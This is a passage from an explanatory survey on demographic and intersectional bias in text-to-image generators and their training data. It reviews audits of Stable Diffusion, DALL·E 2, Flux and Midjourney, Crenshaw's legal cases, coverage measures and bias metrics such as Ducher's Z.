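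The evidence for this kind of harm comes mostly from psychology. *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale* (Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues, 2022) cites research in which repeated exposure to stereotyped images, real or fake, made social categories more rigid in people's minds, and in which such stereotypes predicted discrimination and hostility. By this argument, images can do harm without exaggerating real differences. Associating a group with construction work is more likely to harm people than associating it with beards, because people need jobs and others judge them by whether they seem to belong in one. Measurement can show that an association exists, and sometimes that it exceeds the real difference, but an argument that it harms anyone has to rest on what the association is about.

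### Early audits of Stable Diffusion and DALL·E 2

Most of the evidence about stereotypes in image generators comes from their output. Researchers generate pictures from written prompts and compare them with labour statistics, search results or photographs. None of the audits described below compares a model's output with its training data. That comparison needs an open dataset such as LAION-400M, where researchers have studied, for example, how crime-related words in captions vary with perceived race.

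Bianchi and colleagues used Stable Diffusion to generate 100 pictures for each of ten descriptions and ten occupations, with prompts that began "a photo of the face of". "An attractive person" produced faces close to a white ideal, with features such as pale skin and blue eyes. The model generated white women for emotional and seductive people, women for people cleaning, and faces with dark skin for "a poor person", "a thug" and "a person stealing". The researchers interpreted these faces themselves and had no outside statistics to compare them with.

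A classifier labelled 99% of the generated software developers white, compared with 56% in US labour statistics. It labelled every generated flight attendant female, although women are only a slight majority in the job. The gap for software developers probably reflects both an association with the occupation and a general default to white people, because Naik and Nushi found that Stable Diffusion also drew mostly white people for the prompt "person". The darker skin of the housekeepers is better evidence of an association, since it goes against that default.

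Prompts that named a group also revealed associations. "An Ethiopian man and his car" produced a scene of poverty, while the same prompt with "American" did not. In some cases the model kept showing poverty even when Bianchi and colleagues added the word "wealthy". They deliberately presented striking cases to draw attention to the problem, so their results show that such stereotypes occurred, but not how common they were across ordinary prompts.

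Naik and Nushi took a more systematic approach with DALL·E 2 and the first version of Stable Diffusion. They used 50 pictures per prompt and had three people label each one. They found that only 8 of 43 occupations came close to US workforce figures in DALL·E 2's pictures, and 7 in Stable Diffusion's.

Across occupations, the correlation between women's share of the pictures and their share of the jobs was 0.84 for DALL·E 2 and 0.87 for Stable Diffusion, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship. Both models roughly reproduced which jobs employ more women, but they exaggerated many of the majorities. DALL·E 2 drew almost no women as chief executives or programmers, and Stable Diffusion drew almost no men as nurses or housekeepers. Bordalo and colleagues describe much the same exaggeration in people. Some jobs didn't fit this pattern. Stable Diffusion drew too many women as pilots and police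 officers, which understates the real gender gap in those jobs.

Naik and Nushi also tested personality traits, using only DALL·E 2 because Stable Diffusion often drew something other than a person. Everyone DALL·E 2 drew as "intelligent", "rational" or "decisive" was a man, as was everyone it drew as "boastful" or "gullible". Women were at least half of the people it drew for "warm", "affectionate" and "sensitive". For plain "person", 70% were men, so some traits raised the share of men and others lowered it. As with attractiveness, there is no real-world count of intelligent people by gender to compare these pictures with.

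### Newer open models

In a 2025 study, Porikli and Porikli generated about 16,000 pictures on 160 topics with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the newer Flux-1, and had people label them. The comparison gives some idea of what has changed since the early models. They paired prompts, such as high-income jobs (including doctor and scientist) with low-income jobs (including janitor and teacher). Comparing the two halves of a pair largely removes the effect of a model's default.

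| People shown | SD 1.5, high-income | SD 1.5, low-income | Flux-1, high-income | Flux-1, low-income |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| White | 70% | 43% | 96% | 88% |
| Latino | 3% | 32% | 2% | 8% |
| Women | 5% | 15% | 2% | 20% |

A severe racial imbalance in a model's images can hide an association between race and income. The share of white people differs between high-income and low-income jobs by 27 percentage points in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and by 8 in Flux-1. The smaller gap is hardly an improvement, because Flux-1 shows almost everyone as white and so shows few people of other groups in any job. The low-income images were less skewed by gender, and there the gap between the two job types grew from 10 points to 18.

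The people drawn also differed between favourable and unfavourable descriptions. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, women made up 61% of the people drawn for descriptions such as "attractive", "smart" and "successful", but 9% for ones such as "ignorant" and "poor". In Flux-1 the figures were 32% and 12%. The favourable group mixes looks with competence, so its higher share of women doesn't necessarily show a bias in their favour. Naik and Nushi had found only men among the people DALL·E 2 drew as "intelligent" or "rational". Of the people Stable Diffusion drew, 7% were overweight for favourable descriptions and 29% for unfavourable ones.

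Emotion is linked to both gender and status. Prompts for negative emotions lowered the share of women from 48% to 28% in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and from 65% to 50% in Flux-1. *Using complex prompts to identify fine-grained biases in image generation through ChatGPT-4o* (Ferreira, 2025) describes a consistent result from an earlier study of Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and DALL·E 2, in which the generated women looked younger and happier than the men. Ferreira argues that this difference matters because people associate smiling with service jobs and a neutral or angry face with power.

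Porikli and Porikli compared the generated pictures with 8,000 results from Google Image Search. In the search results, race differed much less between the favourable and unfavourable prompts, although men still predominated for negative actions, attributes and emotions. The models may therefore exaggerate what is on the web, but search results are a weak stand-in for training data because a search engine ranks its pictures and its operator can change the ranking.

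The largest audit, *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, covers far more of everyday life. It ran 3,217 prompts that didn't mention gender through five models from the Flux and Stable Diffusion 3 families and analysed about 2.3 million pictures. Women made up 88% of the people shown looking after babies, 83% of those shopping and 68% of those doing laundry. They were 3% of the people mowing lawns, 8% of those maintaining cars and 24% of those in pictures from a group of prompts about making money. When the prompts were ranked by share of women, the order was similar across models, especially for activities and occupations. This suggests a common source, such as web pictures, though it doesn't prove one.

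Most of these activities have no official statistics, so the audit compares only occupations with real-world data, using US figures for 365 of them. The table uses the audit's results for three of the models to show the percentage of occupations in which each model exaggerated the real majority.

| Model | Jobs with mostly men | Jobs with mostly women |
|---|---:|---:|
| Flux | 86% | 61% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 85% | 53% |
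| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 82% | 41% |

Both columns should be high if the models only exaggerated real differences, and the second should be close to zero if they only drew too many men. The results look like a mixture of the two. The audit calls this amplification, a term that other researchers use only for comparisons with the training data.

Gupta and Brown found a clear association between gender and occupation, as well as a general surplus of men. The four Stable Diffusion models they tested drew women 42% of the time for jobs historically associated with women, but the overall totals imply a figure of only about 5% for the ten jobs associated with men. A general surplus of men could lower both figures but couldn't by itself produce the gap between them. The newest model, Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, came closest to the workforce figures on average. Men made up 45% of the teachers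 it drew, compared with 76% to 83% in the earlier versions. However, it drew 98% of pilots as men, compared with 80% to 88% in the earlier versions and 91% in the actual workforce.

Clothes and colours also carry gender associations. Li, Chang and Chen (2025), in *How Bias Binds*, examined prompts such as "an assistant wearing a pink hat". In the embeddings of CLIP's text encoder, "pink" was close to the researchers' reference point for women and "hat" was closer to the one for men. They then measured how far Stable Diffusion 1.5's output was from an even split of men and women (scored as 0), rather than from the proportions in the world or the training data. Adding such contexts raised the score for assistants from 0.26 to 0.35 but lowered it for nurses from 0.97 to 0.63. *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search* (2025) also gives examples in which "pink",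 "child" and reading made a generated person more likely to be a woman.

Some of the associations with clothing are sexual. In *A Large Scale Analysis*, women made up 83% of the people shown with underwear and swimwear, a higher share than with any other kind of object. OpenAI suspected a similar skew in its own training data when its filters for sexual pictures removed too many pictures of women. Counting men and women doesn't fully measure sexualisation, because it doesn't record how revealing the clothes are or how the person is posing.

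### Commercial generators

Companies rarely disclose their image generators' training data, so audits of commercial models can compare the generated images only with the real world or with other images. In one very small audit from 2024, Ferreira asked ChatGPT-4o to write short scenes about judges, pastors, poets and rappers and to illustrate them with DALL·E 3, an OpenAI image generator. All 20 judges and all 20 pastors were white men. Women appeared in the background of 12 of the pictures of judges, so counting everyone pictured would have missed the difference in status. Ferreira treats judges as a mostly female occupation in the United States, whereas Gupta and Brown report that 34% are women. By either account, the images underrepresent women as judges.

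Gupta and Brown also ran a small test of OpenAI's GPT-image-1, with 20 pictures for each of five jobs. Men made up just under 70% of the people shown, compared with 84.5% for the Stable Diffusion models on the same jobs. The comparison is biased in the OpenAI model's favor, because they chose the five jobs on which the Stable Diffusion models were most stereotyped.

*HumanCentric-Scenes-AI* (2026) describes a test of Midjourney on 67 occupations without a stated gender. Men appeared in 82.1% of the pictures when the prompt named the occupation and 65.7% when it described the work instead. Women appeared for 11 of the named jobs. Of the eight of those with a US figure available, seven employ mostly women. Because the test used one picture per job and wording, it can show this overall tendency but not the share of women in any particular job.

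A much larger audit instead named the group in the prompt and measured a trait. Alvero, Dennison and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*, tested 27 generators, including GPT Image 2, Google's Nano Banana Pro and Midjourney v8. Their prompts combined one of 14 racial, ethnic and national labels with a gender and one of eight jobs, and never mentioned looks. Because the prompt specifies the group, a model's default choice of group can't explain the differences. The result therefore corresponds directly to the comparison between groups in the formula for data association bias.

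Software trained on human ratings of attractiveness scored the faces. Faces from prompts for white people had the highest average score across its three measures, and faces from prompts for Nigerians scored lowest on all three. Because the software might score white faces higher whatever their source, Alvero and colleagues also ran it on photographs of real people from research collections.

| Measure | White–Black gap, generated faces | White–Black gap, photographs |
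|---|---:|---:|
| SCUT | 0.61 | 0.23 |
| MEBeauty | 0.74 | 0.38 |
| CelebA/SwinFace | 0.17 | 0.03 |

The gaps are measured in standard deviations, and on every measure the gap is larger between generated faces than between photographed ones. Differences in skin lightness, apparent age and other measured features explained little of the gap between generated faces on MEBeauty and about a quarter of it on SCUT. This is good evidence that the generators exaggerate a difference found in photographs, but not that they exaggerate their own training data, which may contain far more models and celebrities than a research collection does. The ranking by race also depends on software whose scores agree only moderately with human ratings.

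Alvero and colleagues also tested whether generated faces affect how people treat real job applicants, which most audits have to assume. They asked 570 American adults to judge applicants whose profiles had ordinary photographs, retouched photographs or generated faces. Every participant also judged the same 12 real applicants, mixed in with the others. Participants who saw generated faces chose 72.5% of these real applicants for an interview, compared with 77.4% among those who saw ordinary photographs, and they also trusted the applicants less. Retouched photographs had no such effect. The researchers had chosen highly attractive generated faces, which also differed from the photographs in polish and demographic mix, so the experiment can't show that a racial or gender stereotype caused the result.

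## Intersectional bias: what appears only when attributes are combined

An auditor who checks a dataset by gender and then by race can miss a group that is absent only when the two are combined. The idea comes from employment law. *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex* (Crenshaw, 1989) examines how American courts treated Black women who sued their employers. Its first example is *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors*, which a federal court in Missouri decided in 1976.

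Five Black women argued that General Motors' seniority system prolonged the effects of past discrimination. The company had hired no Black women before 1964, and all those it hired after 1970 lost their jobs in a recession because the seniority system required it to lay off the newest employees first. The court refused to let the women combine their claims of race and sex discrimination, warning of new protected classes "governed only by the mathematical principles of permutation and combination". It saw no sex discrimination in the earlier hiring because the company had employed women, all of them white, for years. It recommended moving the race claim into another lawsuit, brought by Black men against the company for race discrimination.

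General Motors employed women and Black people, but neither fact shows whether it employed Black women. The law article *IV. The Race Plus Sex Theory of Discrimination* recounts a similar, earlier mistake by a lower court in *Phillips v. Martin Marietta*. The company refused to hire women with pre-school children but hired men who had them. The lower court found no sex discrimination because women held 75% to 80% of the jobs, but a group can hold most of the jobs even when the employer completely excludes part of that group. The Supreme Court set the lower court's result aside in 1971.

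Later courts were more willing to hear combined claims. An appeals court partly reversed the General Motors ruling in 1977 and wrote that it did not "subscribe entirely" to the reasoning about race and sex. In 1980 another appeals court accepted a claim from a Black woman who showed that every job she had applied for went to a man or a white woman.

### Adding up and interacting

Crenshaw argues that Black women's disadvantages can take different forms. Sometimes their experience matches that of white women, and sometimes that of Black men. Often they face the combined effects of race and sex discrimination. Sometimes they face discrimination specifically as Black women, which she says is not the sum of race and sex discrimination. Scales-Trent makes the same distinction in *Black Women and the Constitution*, calling the combination of the two statuses "not only additive, but synergistic".

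The difference between an additive effect and an interactive one is easy to state with numbers. Suppose that in some collection of pictures 20% of white men, 14% of white women and 12% of South Asian men are doctors. Being a woman lowers the rate by 6 points among white people, and being South Asian lowers it by 8 points among men. If the two effects simply add up, the rate for South Asian women is 20 − 6 − 8 = 6%. The interaction is whatever is left over:

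$$I = (r_{\text{SA women}} - r_{\text{SA men}}) - (r_{\text{white women}} - r_{\text{white men}})$$

Here r is the share of each group who are doctors. If 6% of South Asian women are doctors, both brackets are −6 points and the interaction is zero. If only 1% are, the first bracket becomes −11 points and the interaction is −5 points, which neither attribute explains by itself.

Strictly, only the second case is an intersectional bias, because the first can be predicted from gender and race separately. But 6% is still the lowest rate of the four groups, and South Asian women are rare among the doctors in either case. Crenshaw's concern covers both cases, so people at an intersection can fare worst even in a dataset with no interaction between gender and race.

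The answer can also depend on whether effects are added or multiplied. In the example, white women are doctors 70% as often as white men. If the same ratio held among South Asian people, the expected rate for South Asian women would be 8.4% (70% of 12%), not the 6% predicted by adding the effects. An actual rate of 7% would be above the additive prediction but below the multiplicative one. A study that reports an interaction therefore has to state which prediction it used.

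### The share expected from the margins

For the question of who appears at all, the usual prediction multiplies the marginal shares:

$$\text{ratio} = \frac{P(a, b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}$$

P(a, b) is the share of pictures showing people with both attributes, and P(a) and P(b) are the shares for each attribute. If 5% of the people in a dataset belong to one group and 10% to another, and the two attributes are unrelated, 0.5% belong to both, or 5,000 in a million. They are rare only because each attribute is rare. If a dataset of a million people contained 2,000 of them, the ratio P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b)) would be 0.4, and the shortfall of 3,000 would be specific to the combination. The base-2 logarithm of this ratio is the pointwise mutual information already used for groups and roles, applied here to two attributes of the same person.

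The invented dataset of 1,000 doctors and nurses, in which 40% of the people are women and 30% are South Asian, gives these results:

| Perceived group | Actual share | Expected share | Ratio |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| White women | 34% | 28% | 1.21 |
| White men | 36% | 42% | 0.86 |
| South Asian women | 6% | 12% | 0.50 |
| South Asian men | 24% | 18% | 1.33 |

All four groups are exactly 6 points away from their expected share. The gaps in a two-by-two table are always equal in size, because when the marginal shares are fixed, a shortfall in one cell must be offset by an equal excess in each neighbouring cell. White men are therefore 6 points short too, although they are the largest group in the dataset. The ratio is more informative, since South Asian women appear at half the expected rate and white men at 86% of it. Even so, the calculation only shows that gender and race are related, and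 deciding which groups this disadvantages takes a separate argument.

The product of the margins is not a target for a dataset. Women outnumber men among the very old, for example, so a dataset that matched the population would contain more very old women than the product predicts. An auditor needs to compare the dataset with both the product and a census or another reference distribution. The first comparison shows whether a shortage is specific to the combination, and the second shows whether there is a shortage at all.

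Hong and colleagues' study of the DataComp web collection shows why the first comparison matters. They found fewer pictures of women in their sixties than of men that age, but women made up only about 41% of the single faces in their sample, so we would expect some shortage at any age. The finding points to a particular shortage of older women only if women make up well under 41% of the people pictured in their sixties.

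### Associations that cancel out

An association can be strong within every group yet disappear when each attribute is examined separately. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 people, split equally by gender and between two ethnic groups, A and B.

| Perceived group | Doctors | Others | Share who are doctors |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Women, group A | 40 | 210 | 0.16 |
| Men, group A | 10 | 240 | 0.04 |
| Women, group B | 10 | 240 | 0.04 |
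| Men, group B | 40 | 210 | 0.16 |

There are 50 doctors among the 500 women and 50 among the 500 men, and groups A and B have the same counts. The rate is 0.10 in each case, so every single-attribute association is zero. If the target is equal shares, there is no representational imbalance either. But when gender and group are combined, two of the four cells contain four times as many doctors as the other two.

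A model that copied this dataset faithfully would pass a simple audit, because half the people it drew for "a doctor" would be women and half would belong to group A. The pattern would appear when a prompt named one of the attributes, provided the training captions named it too. "A female doctor" would produce women from group A 80% of the time, and "a doctor from group B" would produce men 80% of the time.

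Data association bias, the measure that Alabdulmohsin and colleagues use, can detect this if the auditor adds the four cells to the list of groups. The rate is 0.16 for women in group A and 0.08 for everyone else (60 of 750), which gives a bias of 0.08. But gender alone or ethnicity alone can also produce such a gap, so the auditor still has to check how much of it the single attributes explain.

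Partial cancellation is much more likely than perfect cancellation in pictures from the web. If men in group B included 20 doctors instead of 40, then 10% of all women and 6% of all men would be doctors. Someone who looked only at gender would conclude that the dataset links women with medicine. That would be true in group A, where 16% of the women and 4% of the men are doctors, but in group B men would be twice as likely as women to be doctors.

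### Empty cells and coverage

In the extreme case, a combination of attributes has hardly any pictures. Asudeh, Jin and Jagadish (2018), in *Assessing and Remedying Coverage for a Given Dataset*, developed a way to find such combinations. They call any choice of values for one or more attributes a pattern, so "Hispanic" is a pattern and "widowed, Hispanic" is a more specific one. A pattern is covered if at least τ records match it, where τ is a threshold that someone has to choose.

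If a dataset has too few Hispanic people, it must also have too few widowed Hispanic people, and listing every such combination would obscure the useful information. Asudeh and colleagues therefore look for maximal uncovered patterns, which fall below the threshold even though every more general version of them meets it. With a threshold of one employee, "Black woman" was such a pattern in General Motors' workforce before 1964, which included women and Black people but no Black women. In Balestrio's test of Gemini, software found no Black people in 1,600 pictures, so the maximal uncovered pattern is "Black", and the absence of Black women follows from it.

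Asudeh and colleagues tried the method on records of 6,889 people that the news organisation ProPublica had collected while investigating software that predicts reoffending. They used sex, age group, race and marital status, with a threshold of ten records. Every value met the threshold on its own, but there were 65 maximal uncovered patterns, 19 of which combined just two attributes. The data contained only two widowed Hispanic people, and both had reoffended several times, so a model had no other examples of that group to learn from.

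Asudeh and colleagues also tested how a gap in the training data affects predictions. A simple classifier was right 76% of the time overall, but less than half the time for Hispanic women when its training data contained none. Adding 20, 40, 60 and then 80 Hispanic women improved accuracy for that group, with smaller gains after about 40. Without a group's own records, the classifier had to generalise from other people's, which worked better for some groups than for others. When each group was left out, accuracy was 59% for men of "other races" and 39% for women.

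These were rows in a table, and the test set for Hispanic women had only 20 people. An image generator missing a combination would presumably also rely on similar groups, drawing older women, say, from what it had learned about older men and younger women. But the numbers don't carry over, and a threshold suited to a classifier could pass an image dataset that is far too small. Asudeh and colleagues cite a rule of thumb of 20 to 50 records for a small subgroup, while Perera and Patel's face generator drew Black faces badly after training on 150 of them and much better after training on 5,000.

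Coverage also differs from representational imbalance because it depends on a group's number of pictures, not its share of the dataset. In a dataset as large as LAION-5B, a very rare combination can still have enough pictures to count as covered. The survey *Representation Bias in Data* (2022) compares coverage with representation rate, which measures how evenly the data is divided among groups. It concludes that representation rate gives the stronger guarantee but is harder to achieve.

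Pictures are also harder to check because they seldom come with labels for race or gender. Mousavi, Shahbazi and Asudeh (2023) point out in *Data Coverage for Detecting Representation Bias in Image Datasets* that showing that a group has enough pictures takes much less work than showing that it has too few. With a threshold of 100, someone can stop after finding 100 members of the group, but may have to look at every picture to show that there are fewer. They propose showing paid workers a set of pictures and asking whether at least one shows, for example, an Asian woman. A "no" rules out the entire set. After a "yes", the program splits the set in half and asks again. This works well for rare groups because most of the answers are "no".

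Classifiers would be cheaper still, but their false positives can outnumber the real members of a small intersectional group. If a group makes up 0.5% of a dataset of 100,000 pictures, a classifier that recognises every member but wrongly adds 1% of everyone else would count 500 real members and 995 other people. It would put the group's share at about 1.5%, three times the true figure. Mousavi and colleagues found a case in which only 8% of the faces that a well-known program labelled female belonged to women.

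Human labellers also make mistakes, and they may do so more often for some combinations of attributes than for others. In experiments with 292 mostly white American undergraduates, participants made errors about the gender of Black women and strongly associated being Black with being male. Labellers who made the same errors would count some Black women as Black men, making Black women seem scarcer in the data than they are.

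### Stereotypes about a combination

A combination can also have its own stereotypes. The psychologists Negin Ghavami and Letitia Anne Peplau tested this in *An Intersectional Analysis of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes* (2013) by asking students to list attributes of groups defined by ethnicity, gender or both. W. W. Norton's textbook chapter *2.2 Sexism and Stereotypes* reports that students gave the combined groups attributes they did not list for ethnicity or gender alone. For instance, they described Middle Eastern women as quiet, as family-oriented and as housewives, but did not describe Middle Eastern people in general or Middle Eastern men this way.

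Part of that description could come from stereotypes about women of any ethnicity. An attribute is specific to the combination only if it is missing from both the list for women and the list for Middle Eastern people. Likewise, the interaction in the numerical examples is what remains after accounting for the effect of each attribute alone.

The stereotypes students listed for an ethnic group with no stated gender resembled those they listed for its men more than those for its women. Of the 15 stereotypes they most often gave for Black people, 12 were also in the top 15 for Black men and only 5 were in the top 15 for Black women. If captions and prompts follow the same pattern, an audit that uses the prompt "a Black person" will mostly measure what the model has learned about Black men.

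Language models can absorb differences of this kind from text. *Unequal Representations* (Lepori, 2020) found bias against Black women in word embeddings from both GloVe, which gives each word a fixed embedding, and BERT, whose embeddings change with the sentence. Lepori distinguishes between a difference in representation and a stereotype. An embedding can represent Black women differently from Black men and white women without associating them with any particular stereotype, so a search for known stereotypes can miss the difference. Image generators usually use other text encoders, such as CLIP's, so these results are a reason to test those encoders for the same bias but don't show that they have it.

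### Evidence from generated pictures

In the best-known early result, DALL·E 2, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion all tended to depict "poor" people as men with darker skin. For *A Friendly Face* (2023), Fraser, Kiritchenko and Nejadgholi prompted the three models for portraits of people described by 32 adjectives, in opposite pairs such as "poor" and "wealthy". In October 2022 they generated 12 pictures per adjective from each model, and they labelled perceived gender, skin colour and age themselves.

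This went against the models' defaults. All three drew mostly lighter-skinned people for "a person", and Midjourney and Stable Diffusion drew mostly women. Few other adjectives led those two models to draw darker skin, whereas DALL·E 2 drew a wider range of skin colours. "Traditional" tended to produce darker-skinned women, whom Midjourney usually showed in traditional dress, and "competitive" leaned slightly towards darker-skinned men in Midjourney and Stable Diffusion. No adjective led Midjourney to draw mainly older women.

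Twelve pictures is a very small sample, and Fraser and colleagues call their results preliminary. They also agreed less often about skin colour than about gender. With 32 adjectives, a few would show an unusual combination of gender and skin colour by chance. The same adjective is much less likely to do so by chance in three models, so the result for "poor" is more credible than the rest.

Fraser and colleagues plotted the average skin colour for each adjective against the average gender. Two separate averages can't show how the attributes combine, so the finding doesn't establish an interaction, meaning an effect specific to people with both attributes. Suppose 9 of the 12 people drawn as "poor" had darker skin and 9 were men. The number of darker-skinned men could then be anything from 6 to 9, and would be about 7 if skin colour and gender were unrelated. The finding fits a model that links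 poverty with dark skin and, separately, with men. It is still intersectional in Crenshaw's broader sense, because it identifies a group to which both associations apply.

Flux-1 generated mostly men for a group of unfavourable descriptions that included "poor" (Porikli and Porikli, 2025), which is consistent with the gender half of the association.

In a 2023 study of Stable Diffusion, Sourojit Ghosh and Aylin Caliskan found that the model heavily sexualised women of colour. When prompted for a person, it favoured light-skinned Western men and almost never showed nonbinary or Indigenous people. *I don't see myself represented here at all* (Ghosh, Lutz and Caliskan, 2024) summarises these results.

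Some of that sexualisation may come from gender alone, since image generators show women in underwear and swimwear far more often than men. If the rate of sexualisation differs between women of colour and white women, gender cannot be the whole explanation. For the bias to be more than the sum of separate gender and race effects, that difference would also have to be larger than the one between men of colour and white men. The prompts from the 2023 study would allow this comparison because they specify a gender, a country or continent, or both, as in "a front-facing photo of a woman from Bangladesh".

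In the 2024 study, Ghosh and colleagues used the same prompts with Stable Diffusion 2.1 and interviewed 14 users about pictures of people who shared their gender or nationality. One participant was nonbinary and Indian. People with marginalised identities reported most of the harm, including stereotypes, dehumanising pictures and an absence of anyone like themselves. The researchers interviewed no more than two people from any country and don't claim that the participants speak for their cultures. The interviews show that people recognise and resent these depictions, which counting pictures can't show, but they don't show how common the depictions are.

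More recent work varies several attributes at once. *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (Shukla, 2025) presents BiasConnect, a tool for studying how biases along different dimensions interact in image generators. Alvero and colleagues combined attributes in the prompts of their 2026 audit, but the gaps they found between white and Black faces are averages over both genders. These averages don't show whether the gap differs between women and men, which would be evidence of an interaction.

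Li and colleagues' 2025 experiment with Stable Diffusion 1.5 comes closer to measuring an interaction, although it combined jobs with contexts such as a pink hat, not two social identities. Adding the contexts made the gender skew worse for assistants and milder for nurses, so nobody could have predicted both changes from the contexts' average effect.

### How many combinations to check

The judge's worry about permutation and combination applies to datasets too. Ten attributes with five values each have only 50 single values but almost 10 million complete combinations. Asudeh and colleagues also count patterns that leave some attributes open, which brings the total to about 60 million (6¹⁰). If the 12.8 million DataComp pairs that Hong and colleagues examined were spread evenly, there would be roughly one for each complete combination.

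Discrimination against a narrowly defined group is harder to prove because the numbers are small. In *Moore v. Hughes Helicopter*, a case Crenshaw discusses, the court limited a Black woman to statistics about Black women when she tried to show discrimination in promotions. It then found that promoting just two Black women to supervisor would have produced the expected number, and it was unwilling to infer discrimination from so small a shortfall.

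Testing many combinations also produces false positives. The ten attributes give 1,125 combinations of two values. Even if none had a real interaction, tests at the usual 5% level would flag about 56 of them.

Much of the growth is avoidable. Asudeh and colleagues let the user limit how many attributes a pattern can combine, and a limit of two reduces the 60 million patterns in this example to fewer than 1,200. Someone who knows the subject can then remove combinations that are impossible or don't matter. In the ProPublica records, Asudeh and colleagues excluded people under 20 who weren't single and anyone whose marital status was unknown.

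Any limit on how many attributes are combined can miss bias, because the cancellation in the example of the doctors can also happen one level further down. With three attributes of two values each, the rate can be the same for every pair of values and still differ fourfold between the eight full combinations. This is a reason to choose the combinations carefully, not to stop at one attribute, where even the gap at General Motors would go unnoticed.

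Crenshaw also observes that courts applied the worry about combining attributes selectively. A white man who alleges reverse discrimination is usually combining race and sex too, because his employer may treat white women and Black men well. She found no case in which a court had rejected such a claim for combining them. Not every possible combination deserves attention. Evidence of exclusion and stereotyping gives good reason to check for bias against Black women or older women, but there is little reason to check for bias against left-handed people with red hair.

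## Whether the three are separate kinds of bias

The division into representational, stereotypical and intersectional bias does not seem to come from any single work. In *Metrics for Dataset Demographic Bias* (2023), Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar recognised only two main types, representational and stereotypical. They counted a link between two demographic attributes, such as gender and age, as stereotypical. In *Unmasking LAION-5B* (2026), an audit of LAION's largest collection, the same researchers listed all three types and cited different earlier work for each. They cited the economic account by Bordalo and colleagues, among other work, for stereotypes, and a 2018 study of commercial gender classifiers for intersectional bias.

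The division into representational, stereotypical and intersectional bias could still be a good one even though nobody designed it. The case for it rests on three claims: each kind of bias can occur without the others, each affects a model differently, and each has its own causes.

### The case for the division

The invented examples show that each kind of bias can occur alone. The dataset of 800 men and 200 women had an imbalance but no association, the balanced dataset with mostly male doctors had an association but no imbalance, and the four groups whose associations cancelled out had a skew that didn't show up in any single attribute. Real data can come close to these cases. AffectNet is a large collection of face photographs labelled by expression. Face-analysis software classified 50.5% of the faces in AffectNet's main training set as women's, but only 28% of the angry faces and as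 many as 60% of the happy ones.

In *Less can be more*, Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and colleagues (2024) used AffectNet to test whether imbalance and association affect a model differently. They trained classifiers to recognise seven expressions, using training sets of about 117,000 faces each. In some sets they created an imbalance by changing the share of women in every expression, and in others they created an association by changing it in only one. They then measured recall separately for women and men, where recall is the percentage of faces with a given expression that the classifier recognised.

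| Missing from the training set | Expression tested | Women's recall minus men's |
|---|---|---:|
| All women | Average of all seven | −6 points |
| All men | Average of all seven | +7 points |
| Angry women | Angry | −44 points |
| Angry men | Angry | +47 points |
| Neutral women | Neutral | −69 points |
| Neutral men | Neutral | +76 points |

Classifiers that saw no women in these training sets still recognised most types of expression nearly as well in women as in men, probably because they generalised from men's faces. The main exception was anger, for which recall was 24 points lower for women. When only angry women were missing, gender helped predict anger during training, so the classifier could improve its score by never labelling a woman angry.

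An image generator would probably respond differently to an imbalance, because it produces faces, whereas a classifier only labels the faces it is given. A generator trained only on men would be unlikely to produce women. So although the experiment supports the claim that imbalance and association have different effects, it doesn't show that imbalance matters less in image generators. It also tested only gender, so it provides no evidence about combined attributes.

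The claim about causes is the weakest of the three, because a single source could produce all three biases. If a stock-photo site mostly hired smiling women in their twenties, its photos would raise women's share of a dataset, associate women with happiness and make older women scarce relative to older men. Dominguez-Catena and colleagues found the last two patterns in LAION-5B, although most of the faces were male. They didn't trace either pattern to a source, so the two may have one cause or several.

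### A third kind or a finer level of detail

Intersectional bias could simply be imbalance or association measured for narrower groups. South Asian women are a group, just as women are, with a share of the dataset and a percentage who are doctors, so the usual formulas apply to them unchanged. The LAION-5B audit in fact used one formula, Ducher's Z, for both stereotypical and intersectional bias:

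$$Z = \begin{cases} \dfrac{p_{gh} - p_g p_h}{\min(p_g, p_h) - p_g p_h} & \text{if } p_{gh} > p_g p_h \\[2ex] \dfrac{p_{gh} - p_g p_h}{p_g p_h - \max(0,\; p_g + p_h - 1)} & \text{if } p_{gh} < p_g p_h \end{cases}$$

Here p_g and p_h are the shares of people with each of two attributes, and p_gh is the share with both. The numerator is the gap between the actual overlap and the overlap expected if the attributes were unrelated. The denominator is the largest gap possible given p_g and p_h, so Z runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 when there is no gap.

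In the invented table of doctors and nurses, women were 40% of the people and nurses were 50%, so female nurses would have been 20% if gender and job were unrelated. The actual share was 30%, which gives a Z of 0.5. South Asian women were 6% of the people instead of the expected 12%, which gives a Z of −0.5. The link between women and nursing counts as stereotypical bias and the shortage of South Asian women as intersectional bias, but the formula treats job and race the same way.

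The objection is therefore right about pairs of attributes, but less convincing when a role depends on the combination of two attributes. In the example where the associations cancelled out, every Z is zero, and the skew appears only in a table that combines gender, ethnicity and job. The LAION-5B audit compared age, gender, race and emotion two at a time, so it couldn't have found a pattern like this.

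Some human stereotypes also exist only for a combination of groups. In 2019, 426 people in the United States listed the words they thought most people associated with various groups of women. Gans, Bergstrom and colleagues (2026) analysed the answers in *Intersectional stereotypes*. "Religious" came up 18 times for old Black women, but only twice for Black women and three times for old women. "Discriminated against" came up 13 times for old Arab women and never for Arab women or old women. The only word of this kind for old White women was "cheap".

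However, most of the words were not specific to a combination. The table shows how much of each group's list overlapped with those for the two broader groups.

| Group | Overlap with women of the same race | Overlap with old women |
|---|---:|---:|
| Old White women | 41% | 69% |
| Old Black women | 56% | 54% |
| Old Arab women | 63% | 55% |

Gans and colleagues conclude that the rarer identity tends to shape the stereotype more. Arab people are a smaller part of the US population than old people, and old people are a smaller part than White people. The study included no men, so "religious" may be a stereotype of old Black people of either gender, which would still be a combination, but only of age and race.

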